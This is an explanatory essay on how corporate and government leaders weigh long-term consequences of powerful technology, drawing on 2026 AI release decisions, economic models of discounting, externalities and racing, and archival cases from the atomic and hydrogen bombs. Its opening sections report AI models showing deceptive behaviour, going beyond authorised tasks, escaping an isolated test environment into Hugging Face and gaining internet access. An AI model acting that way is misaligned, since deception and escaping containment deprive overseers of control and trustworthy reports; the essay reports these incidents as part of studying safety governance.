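# How leaders of companies and governments weigh the long-term consequences of advanced technology

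## The decisions, the people who make them, and what weighing the long term means

In late September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an artificial intelligence (AI) model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and tended to go beyond authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

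Company and government leaders make choices like this about every powerful technology, and many of these choices have long-term consequences. These are effects, good or bad, that appear years after the decision and often fall on people who had no part in it. One example is harm from a technology released too early. Another is a medical treatment that arrives ten years late because someone held the technology back. The second loss is easier to overlook because nobody can name the people who went without the treatment. Whether leaders weigh such effects in any orderly way is a question for economists, historians, psychologists and political scientists, and AI has given them a new set of decision-makers to study.

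A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the most capable general AI models. The stages of training include pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. Staff often use a new model within the company before customers can, a practice called internal deployment. With a public release, the company normally publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A frontier safety framework contains the company's published general rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. These documents vary a good deal. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies have adopted system cards unevenly and that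 most organisations do not systematically list possible misuses.

### Six decisions and who holds them

Here, a decision-maker is a person or body with authority to approve, stop or regulate a technology. The table shows how power over six decisions is usually divided, though the details differ by company and country.

| Decision | In a company | In a government |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Chief executive and heads of research, within the spending the board allows | Legislature can attach conditions by statute |
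| Using a model internally | Company leadership, advised by safety staff | Legislature can require safeguards or reports; regulators check them |
| Releasing a model | Company leadership, under the board's oversight | Regulators and courts can restrict a product where the law gives them grounds |
| Pausing training or use | Company leadership; the board can insist | Courts and regulators can order it where the law allows; ministers can ask for it |
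| Funding | Board and investors | Legislature votes public money; ministers and agencies spend it |
| Regulating | No formal power, though companies lobby and sign voluntary commitments | Legislators, ministers or a president, regulators |

Inside a company, the people who advise and the people who decide are usually different. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. In 2024, OpenAI described that committee as independent and chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and said company leaders would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases. By the definition above, the advisory group is not a decision-maker, because leadership can reject its recommendations even when it is right about a danger.

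Training attracts less public attention than release. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if no release is planned. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, goes further and proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company describes this as an aspiration.

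Pausing AI training has become a real option in the past few months. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back a large reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It paused again in September, after another model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic delayed pretraining of new models by six weeks, which it says was unrelated to any safety incident, according to the Greek trade site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which credits the American outlet TechCrunch.

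Internal deployment has its own row in the table because a company can allow it and still refuse release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sorts the company's safeguards into research, internal deployment and external deployment. For GPT-6 Astra, the model that preceded GPT-6.1, OpenAI says it set up a "blocking" evaluation that the model had to pass before staff could use it. Jain's remarks suggest that the standard for release to customers is stricter. A safety head has to consider both settings, but the "extremely high bar" in the statement quoted by Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* applies to shipping a model to users. A model used only by employees can still have effects outside the company, and Hugging Face was affected by models that had not yet reached internal deployment.

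All the other decisions depend on funding. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors who agree to that price are betting on many more training runs.

Governments directly hold only some of these powers, but they do use them. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, so legislators already determine some of what the company must document. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over what he called a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Declining to regulate is also a decision, and it has long-term consequences just as passing a law does. President Trump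 has dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and pointed to the economic benefits of the AI boom.

### Five parts of systematic weighing

A leader who weighs long-term consequences systematically follows a routine in which:

1. someone identifies the distant effects of the choice, good and bad;
2. someone estimates them (how likely, how large, when, and for whom);
3. a person with that duty argues for them in front of those who decide;
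4. someone records the effects, the estimates and the arguments; and
5. the result is able to change the decision.

Every later section applies this test to its own evidence.

Weighing the long term is mostly ordinary risk management, with two differences. Ziosi and colleagues list the standard stages as planning, identification, analysis of consequences and likelihood, evaluation against criteria fixed beforehand, and mitigation, with recording and reporting alongside. First, none of these stages consists of a named person arguing the case for people who will live with the decision later, so an organisation could complete all five without giving anyone that job. Second, the safety standard that Ziosi and colleagues prioritise deals only with harm, whereas a fair weighing also has to count the benefits that would be lost through delay.

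Talking about the future is much easier than weighing it. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted a boom in entrepreneurship, economic growth and scientific discovery. The same month Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Both may have been sincere, but a prediction made to a television channel or while leaving a job meets only the first part of the test, which is to name a distant effect. It counts as weighing once somebody attaches an estimate to it, defends it to the people with authority, and could in principle persuade them.

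Serious safety work can fall short of the test too. The Frontier Governance Framework comes close on paper. It commits OpenAI to identify risks, estimate the severity and probability of most of them, document why it accepts what remains, and withhold a model when the remaining risk is too high. But it says little about the long term. Its definition of systemic risk singles out incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion. The older Preparedness Framework tracks only harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow, reparable harm spread thinly over many people is hard to fit into either document, and neither contains a procedure for estimating the benefits lost through delay. The nearest thing to a slow harm on OpenAI's list is "harmful manipulation", which includes undermining democratic processes, and the company calls its approach to that risk exploratory. Jain's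 reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra were also about the near term: whether the model stayed within its authorisation and told users what it had done.

The test covers procedure, which doesn't guarantee a wise decision. A minister can satisfy all five parts and still go ahead with something disastrous, and a chief executive can make a good choice on instinct in an afternoon. The argument for a routine is that other people can check it and that it survives a change of leader. But if a court may later demand the record, people are tempted to write less down or to write with the court in mind.

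The fifth part is the hardest to establish from outside. A rule that states in advance which finding would stop a release is decent evidence, and a case in which a finding did stop one is better. If a process has never changed anything, it may be a formality, or the proposals so far may all have been sound. An outsider would need to see the proposals to know which.

### Where the obstacles arise

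If leaders fail this test, the cause may lie in the individual, the organisation, or the wider political and economic setting. In their interview study *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) call these the micro, meso and macro levels, terms they credit to Rickards and colleagues, who wrote about climate policy.

The individual level covers how people think and deal with one another. Nathan and Hyams give the example of judging a probability by counting past cases, which gives little weight to a catastrophe that has never happened. Obstacles at the organisational level include budgets, promotion and reporting lines, and whether bad news reaches senior managers. Bonta's lawsuit alleges an obstacle of this kind at OpenAI, a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety.

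Leaders make these decisions amid competition between companies and between states. InfoCom reports that OpenAI says pausing its training hurt its competitive position, and that it had to choose without knowing whether other laboratories held to comparable standards. Opponents of a slowdown in the United States make the same argument about China. Nathan and Hyams also describe an economic problem, which they take from earlier writers. The risk from new research is partly an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than the researcher, so the market gives the researcher little reason to avoid it.

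These levels interact, which makes problems hard to diagnose. Rickards and colleagues concluded that even well-meaning senior people can struggle to change much and still keep their positions. Suppose a chief executive approves a product with a serious distant risk. She may be short-sighted, or the warning may never have left the safety team, or she may believe that a rival will release the same thing next month, so that holding back would badly hurt her company and protect nobody. An outsider sees the same approval in all three cases, but a training course could help only with short-sightedness, and a better reporting line only with the lost warning. Nathan and Hyams describe a similar choice for governments. New institutions may be enough unless the trouble comes from the basic structure of politics, in which case reformers have to confront that structure.

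### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical work can show that a perfectly rational leader would neglect the distant future under certain assumptions, but finding out how many leaders are in that position requires evidence about actual leaders.

Archives offer the most direct evidence of how leaders weighed long-term consequences, because minutes and memoranda date from before the outcome was known. However, they favour famous cases. Historians study well-documented decisions, and those are the ones where a technology changed the world or a disaster led to an inquiry. A committee that considered a remote risk and quietly dropped the project has probably left only a few papers that nobody has read. The problem is worse for AI, because most of the relevant papers are recent and belong to private companies.

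Researchers can use surveys and interviews to ask living decision-makers directly about each part of the test. But respondents have chosen to take part, and they describe their own conduct from memory and have reputations to protect. Experiments get around these problems by randomly assigning people to different conditions, so that a difference in their choices has a known cause. They are less realistic, though, because the stakes are usually imaginary, a session may last only twenty minutes, and few heads of government take part.

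Company documents show what a company has committed to. The Frontier Governance Framework, for example, says that OpenAI documents its justification for accepting a risk, but it does not show whether that document exists or whether anyone with authority read it before deciding. Outside checks help but also have limits. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in October 2026; OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, The Straits Times reports.

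Public statements are weaker still, because they are easy to make. In September 2026 Altman pledged that outside evaluators would get the same access as an employee. Critics in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* said that the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors in November gave them much less. According to these critics, only two of the four seemed free to speak to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen its own. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they did not meet the pledge. That judgment seems right on the published terms. The pledge was at least specific enough to check, unlike most remarks about humanity's future.

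Lying in sworn testimony is riskier, since it can be a crime. But witnesses answer only the questions they are asked, often years later and with a lawyer's advice. A complaint such as California's gives one side's account before any court has tested it.

Observed decisions are valuable evidence because they show what leaders gave up or declined to give up, but the motives behind them are hard to determine. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. A delay of that length could reflect concern about long-term effects, but it could just as easily reflect fear of another embarrassing incident or a product that wasn't ready.

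Finally, the record of institutions covers what happens over decades when a country sets up a body to consider the long term. There are few such bodies, and the countries that created them may already have cared more about the future, so it is hard to tell how much of any later difference the bodies made.

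## Why a rational leader may give the distant future little weight

A leader can understand a long-term danger, reason about it correctly, and still give it very little weight. Economists and political scientists have described several ways this happens, five of which are relevant to decisions about technology.

### Discounting

Economists compare sums of money at different dates by working out what each is worth today. If a loss of F arrives in t years and the yearly discount rate is r, its present value (PV) is:

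PV = F / (1 + r)ᵗ

At a discount rate of 7%, a loss of $1 trillion in 50 years counts as about $34 billion today. At 2%, it counts as about $372 billion. If a regulator could prevent the loss by spending $100 billion now, she should do so at the 2% rate but not at the 7% rate, even though the danger is the same.

A good argument for discounting is that money invested now can compensate people for later losses. A government that invests $34 billion at 7% has $1 trillion after 50 years, so spending $100 billion now to prevent a $1 trillion loss then looks wasteful. But governments rarely set the $34 billion aside, which leaves people in 2076 with neither prevention nor compensation. Money also can't make up for some losses, above all deaths.

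The economist Martin Weitzman accepted discounting but argued that uncertainty about the correct rate should make distant losses count for more. Suppose a $1 trillion loss is 50 years away, and discount rates of 2% and 7% are equally likely to be right. The average of the two present values is about $203 billion, which is equivalent to using a single rate of 3.2%, well below the 4.5% midpoint. For a loss 100 years away, the equivalent rate drops to about 2.7%, because the present value at 7% adds almost nothing to the average.

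American regulators currently discount future costs and benefits at 3% and 7% a year. Both rates come from the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the cost-benefit guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In 2023 the Biden administration moved to a central rate of 2%, according to the journal article *Circular A-4* (2025). *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) argues that most of the experts OMB consulted thought fundamental parts of the change ill-advised. In early 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked the new version and reinstated the old one, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The government uses only the 7% rate when it adds up the costs and savings of rules under that order, according to *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* from OIRA,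 the OMB office that reviews regulations. OMB also publishes a separate set of rates every year, but these do not apply to regulatory analysis (OMB, 2026).

At 3%, the trillion-dollar loss is worth about $228 billion today. An agency that follows the guidance and reports both results can reach opposite conclusions about the same $100 billion safeguard. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget* on the 2023 revision called the rate "a normative policy choice made by the analyst". The institute campaigns against regulation, but its opponents could make the same point. Discounting belongs to estimation, the second part of the test of systematic weighing, and the choice of a rate that looks technical can decide the outcome at that stage, before anyone has argued for the people affected.

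### Harm that falls on other people

Discounting would affect a leader's choices even if she bore every consequence herself, but she usually bears only some of them. Suppose a company can earn $20 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm. The company has only $500 billion to lose, so its expected loss is at most $5 billion, which is less than it would earn. The total expected harm is $50 billion, which is more.

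| | For the company | For society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from release | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Loss if the harm occurs | $500 billion | $5 trillion |
| Expected loss, at a 1% chance | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected result | Gain of $15 billion | Loss of $30 billion |

The harm to other people is an externality, and in principle a court could order the company to pay for it. But limited liability means shareholders can lose only what they invested, so the victims would collect a tenth of what they were owed. The further the possible harm exceeds a company's assets, the less the threat of a lawsuit deters the company.

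The conflict does not depend on the risk being exactly 1%, because release has an expected profit for the company at any risk below 4% and an expected cost to society at any risk above 0.4%. A richer company has more reason to be careful, though perhaps not enough. If the company had $1.25 trillion to lose, which is OpenAI's reported valuation, a 1% risk would mean an expected loss of $12.5 billion, still less than its gain from release.

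The table counts only the company's profit as a benefit, but customers normally gain too, and patients or researchers may gain a great deal. If everyone else's gains exceeded $30 billion, release would be worth the risk for society as well, and a rule that prevented it would do harm. Stronger liability can also discourage useful products. Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Limited liability also doesn't protect executives from disgrace, prison or the disaster itself. These considerations narrow the gap between the private and the public interest, but the release in the table would still pay for a company with less than $2 trillion at stake.

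The gap can also be widest where a technology is most attractive. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Industries that society would want to adopt a technology last may therefore be the first to adopt it.

### Competition

Some leaders would give up $15 billion to protect the public, but the sacrifice is harder to justify when a rival is about to release something similar. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a small mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. It uses these quantities:

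- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum called μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than risk-taking.
- s is the level of safety precautions the team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- e is the enmity between teams. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team with capability c and safety level s scores c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its level of enmity toward rivals.

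Take the case in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. On the other side, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has just made its own AI more dangerous by ε. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

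s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if μ is at least as large as en. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ equal to 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. All of them might prefer a safer race, but a team that took more care on its own would only make itself more likely to lose.

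Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can increase the risk. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. This weakens the case for AI companies being open about their progress, although Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

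If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5 in the two-team example where nobody knows anyone's capability, both teams choose complete safety and the risk disappears. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower enmity by sharing discoveries, merging or agreeing on common aims, and that formal agreements could take them out of the equilibrium altogether. Shared risk should also lower enmity, because a leader who believes that a disaster would kill her own family should much prefer a rival's safe success to one. If she races anyway, she may doubt that a disaster is likely, or think that her own team would be more careful than the others.

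The model also leaves out reputation, since it has only one race, with no customers to lose and no later product to sell. A participant in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, argued that developers would need at least some kinds of safety for their systems to be effective in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator. Both changes would make carelessness less rewarding. Much more hostile rivals have also managed to check each other. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to admit each other's inspectors to their missile sites.

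Axios reports in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that AI executives increasingly say they cannot safely slow the race on their own. The model makes that claim plausible but does not prove it. OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some training by weeks in 2026, so a company can slow down a little by itself. How much it would lose by pausing longer depends on how far ahead it is and what its rivals do in the meantime, and the model does not use data for either.

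### Elections

Governments could correct many of these incentives, but elected leaders have incentives of their own. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending, disaster damage and votes across American counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on natural disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

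Disaster preparation was a far better investment than relief. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each $1 spent on preparation prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in all. They acknowledge that the $15 is an average and that the next project might save less if the government has already paid for the most urgent ones. Voters rewarded relief spending, but spending on preparation had no detectable effect on their votes. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one additional vote for roughly every $27,000 spent.

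The paper offers only weak evidence that voters are shortsighted, despite its title. If voters had short memories, spending in the year before an election should have affected their votes more than spending over three years, but the effects were about the same. The form of the spending mattered more than its timing. Voters rewarded direct payments to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, but gave no detectable credit for shared relief such as clearing debris.

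Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, challenge the idea that the public doesn't value prevention at all. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention before relief and 20% would do the reverse. They also asked respondents to judge imaginary governors seeking re-election, and told them that any extra spending meant higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Governors gained 3.3 times as much support from spending more on prevention as from spending more on relief. People can give survey answers that make them look good, so the researchers also examined real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 82% of the 11 disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures put to them at general elections, compared with 75% of legislatures' measures on all subjects over a similar period.

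The two studies can be reconciled, because Gilens and colleagues told their respondents what each governor had done, whereas real voters seldom hear about the flood that a new dam prevented. Politicians may also misjudge the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. In these circumstances, a politician who wants to be re-elected would still underspend on prevention, but the remedy would be to make prevention visible, which is much easier than persuading millions of people to care more about the future. An official who prevents an AI accident also faces the difficulty of showing voters something that didn't happen.

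### Ignorance

So far the leader has known roughly how likely and how large the harm is. With a new technology she usually knows neither. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to steer when people know least about its effects. By the time they understand the effects, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing course is slow and expensive. For example, Acemoglu and Lensman write that schools may adopt AI chatbots, discover years later that students learn less, and be unable to remove the chatbots.

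A rational leader may respond to the Collingridge dilemma by leaving distant effects out of her decision. If she can't tell whether an effect will be good or bad, it gives her no reason to choose one option over another, but next year's revenue or election gives her one. Collingridge instead concluded that decision-makers who can't foresee mistakes should prepare to correct them, by preferring options that are easy to reverse and watching for signs of trouble. That advice works less well when the first serious mistake could be irreversible.

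The poor record of long-range forecasting gives a leader some reason to give the distant future little weight. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts over roughly two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that on average they did no better than simple rules that project the recent past forward. The evidence is more encouraging for slow-moving subjects. In a 2023 study of forecasts that looked up to 25 years ahead, Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders.

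The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with a strong forecasting record, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. A leader who relied on the median forecast would have expected to have more time than she did. But benchmarks measure performance on fixed tests, and a forecaster who is wrong about those could still be right about AI's effects on jobs or safety.

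Ignorance makes distant effects hard to identify and estimate, which undermines every later part of the five-part test. Ignoring those effects isn't neutral, though, because leaving an effect out of the calculation amounts to estimating it at zero, and usually nobody has had to defend that estimate.

### When delay is worth its cost

A leader who overcame all these pressures would still have to decide how long to wait, and waiting also harms people. Economists have built two models of this choice, which lead to quite different recommendations.

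Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a disaster in store. If the disaster comes, some industries that have switched will be unable to switch back. Each year without one makes society more confident that none is coming, so waiting produces information. An industry should switch when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the following product:

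chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if it can't

They illustrate the rule with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology then can't switch back, and the damage is between one and five times an industry's output. At the start, an industry that adopts the technology has about a 0.5% chance each year of being hit by the disaster and being unable to switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, society's estimate of the chance that the technology is disastrous falls from 20% to about 8%. The best plan is to begin with the industries where harm would be smallest and speed up later. Complete adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

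In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because it would do more damage in a disaster, so the loss from getting stuck with it grows along with the benefits. By the model's formula, an industry whose damage would be three times its output stands to lose the equivalent of about 193 years of current output at the lower growth rate and about 1,050 years at the higher rate of 3.8%. The second figure is so large because the discount rate, 4%, is barely above the growth rate, so damage a century away counts for about four-fifths as much as damage today. At a discount rate of 7%, the 1,050 years would shrink to just over 80, so anyone who cites this model in favour of a slow rollout also has to defend its discount rate.

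Private companies in the model adopt the technology too early because they count only part of the damage. A tax equal to the part they ignore would correct this if the government could set it separately for each industry. If it can't, Acemoglu and Lensman show that delaying the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen can still improve outcomes.

Their conclusion depends on their assumptions. When damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth becomes a reason to adopt sooner. If regulation can prevent misuse, quicker adoption may also be best. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many industries use the technology. If people learn mainly from using it, they would learn little during a general delay, and a trial in a few industries would make more sense.

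Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a harsher trade. AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a risk of human extinction. Nobody learns anything along the way, and the only choice is how much of the technology to use. The answer depends on how much people value staying alive compared with getting richer. In the United States a typical estimate puts a year of life at $250,000, about six times what an average person consumes in a year. As people become richer this ratio rises, because extra consumption matters less to them while they have more to lose by dying. Jones's rule is to continue until

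value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 10, so society should keep using the technology until the ratio rises from 6 to 10. With a risk of 2%, the right-hand side is 5, already below 6, so society should not use the technology at all. How long the ratio takes to rise depends on risk aversion, which here measures how fast extra consumption loses its value.

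| Risk aversion | Years of use at 1% risk | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction | Years of use at 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

In the first row, society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for enormous wealth. At a risk aversion of 2 or more, wellbeing has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth would justify only a small risk of extinction. Economists routinely use all three values of risk aversion. Jones says that the 1% and 2% risks are "completely made up", yet moving from one to the other changes the model's result from proceeding for decades to stopping at once. His model is therefore better evidence that the answer is sensitive to the assumptions than it is for any particular answer.

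The discount rate, which is so important to Acemoglu and Lensman's argument, cancels out of this simple version of Jones's model because it scales the extra growth and the lost lives equally. Two leaders could therefore disagree about how much the future matters and still agree on how much AI to use. Wealth could still divide people who agree about the future and about every probability. Extra consumption is worth more to someone who has little, so poor people should be more willing to take the gamble than the executives and ministers who make the decision, most of whom are rich.

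The two models also differ on the value of delay. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, delay is useful because it reveals whether the technology is dangerous. In Jones's simple model, delay provides no information and doesn't make the technology safer, so there is no reason to postpone a gamble that is worth taking. A company that pauses to do safety research is assuming that the research will reduce the danger itself, a possibility that neither model includes.

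Jones identifies longer life as one benefit that could justify much larger risks. Extra wealth matters less to people as they grow richer, but a lower death rate can be weighed directly against the risk of extinction because both concern survival. If AI produced major medical advances, even a society that discounted the future very little might accept a considerable risk to get them. A leader applying either model to a real decision would therefore also need to estimate how much safer the technology would become during a delay and how many people would die waiting for it.

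## What archives show about earlier technologies

Some governments and companies kept good records of the decisions they made about powerful technologies long before AI. In most of the cases below, somebody noticed the long-term effect early and described it fairly well. The failure usually came later, when the warning reached leaders who had already decided or who had no duty to the people affected.

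### The atomic bomb

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb could burn up the atmosphere. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), he thought the heat might make hydrogen in air and water fuse into helium, releasing enough energy for the reaction to spread. His colleague Hans Bethe checked the idea and concluded that this could not happen. A detailed calculation survives in report LA-602, which Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote at Los Alamos in 1946. The report deals mainly with nitrogen, which makes up most of the air.

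A nuclear fire of this kind spreads only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses. The gains would come from nitrogen nuclei reacting with each other. Most of the losses would come from electrons, which give off radiation that escapes through the air instead of heating it. Where the three physicists were unsure of a quantity, they chose a value that made ignition more likely. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, but only by a factor of about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees. Reaching that temperature would have taken a bomb far larger than any then planned. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". They also wrote that further work was highly desirable, because the argument was complex and the experimental data were poor.

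This estimate of an extreme risk is hard to fault, but it is dated too late to have informed the first nuclear explosion, in July 1945. Historians depend largely on recollections for the attitude of the people in charge. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, recalled thinking it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that he said he would have stopped the work if the risk had exceeded about three in a million. That figure rests on her account of a conversation. If a wartime document confirmed it, it would be a model of the fifth part of the test, a finding fixed in advance that could change the decision.

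The physicists correctly concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but the same community sometimes made mistakes in other careful calculations. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord contrasts the ignition question with the Castle Bravo test of 1954. The bomb's designers assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they expected, and fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

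The political effects of using the bomb were examined much less thoroughly. On 31 May 1945, the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists advising the Secretary of War, concluded that the United States should try to keep its nuclear superiority in case international relations deteriorated, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts. By 1 June, it had also concluded that the country should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton told the Chicago scientists about the committee's findings, and seven of them, led by James Franck, quickly wrote a reply.

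In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that secrecy could not protect the American lead in nuclear weapons. They estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the head start and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Franck and his colleagues also proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations, to improve the chances of an agreement on international control.

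If such an agreement was unlikely, they thought even a demonstration might be a mistake, since it would start the race earlier, while waiting would let the United States build up its stockpile. But they admitted that without a demonstration the public might not pay for more research, and that continued secret development might make other countries more suspicious.

The committee's scientific panel replied on 16 June with *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), which fairly described both sides of a disagreement among scientists. The panel could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It did not estimate how fast an arms race would develop or how many lives were at stake on either side, and it said it had no special competence in political and military problems. The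 Interim Committee agreed with the panel on 21 June, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. One member, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, dissented a few days later and asked for a warning to Japan.

Capable people made the long-term argument in the Franck Report, but the committee that received it had already reached its conclusion. Manhattan Project officials later inked out parts of the report, and historians have found no good evidence that President Truman read it. If he had read it and agreed, he could have spared Hiroshima and Nagasaki, at least for a time. Waiting would also have meant more deaths, because the war was killing many thousands of people a week across Asia. It is uncertain whether demonstrating the bomb could have prevented the arms race, since Soviet spies had already told Stalin's government about the project.

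### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought the effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. The bomb's power would have no upper limit, because its builders could always add more fuel. None of the eight members at the meeting supported an all-out effort. Six wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop the weapon, while Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to make the commitment depend on the Soviet response.

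The six took the possibility of a Soviet hydrogen bomb seriously. They thought it far from certain that the Soviet Union would have one within a decade, and argued that if it did, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with hydrogen bombs.

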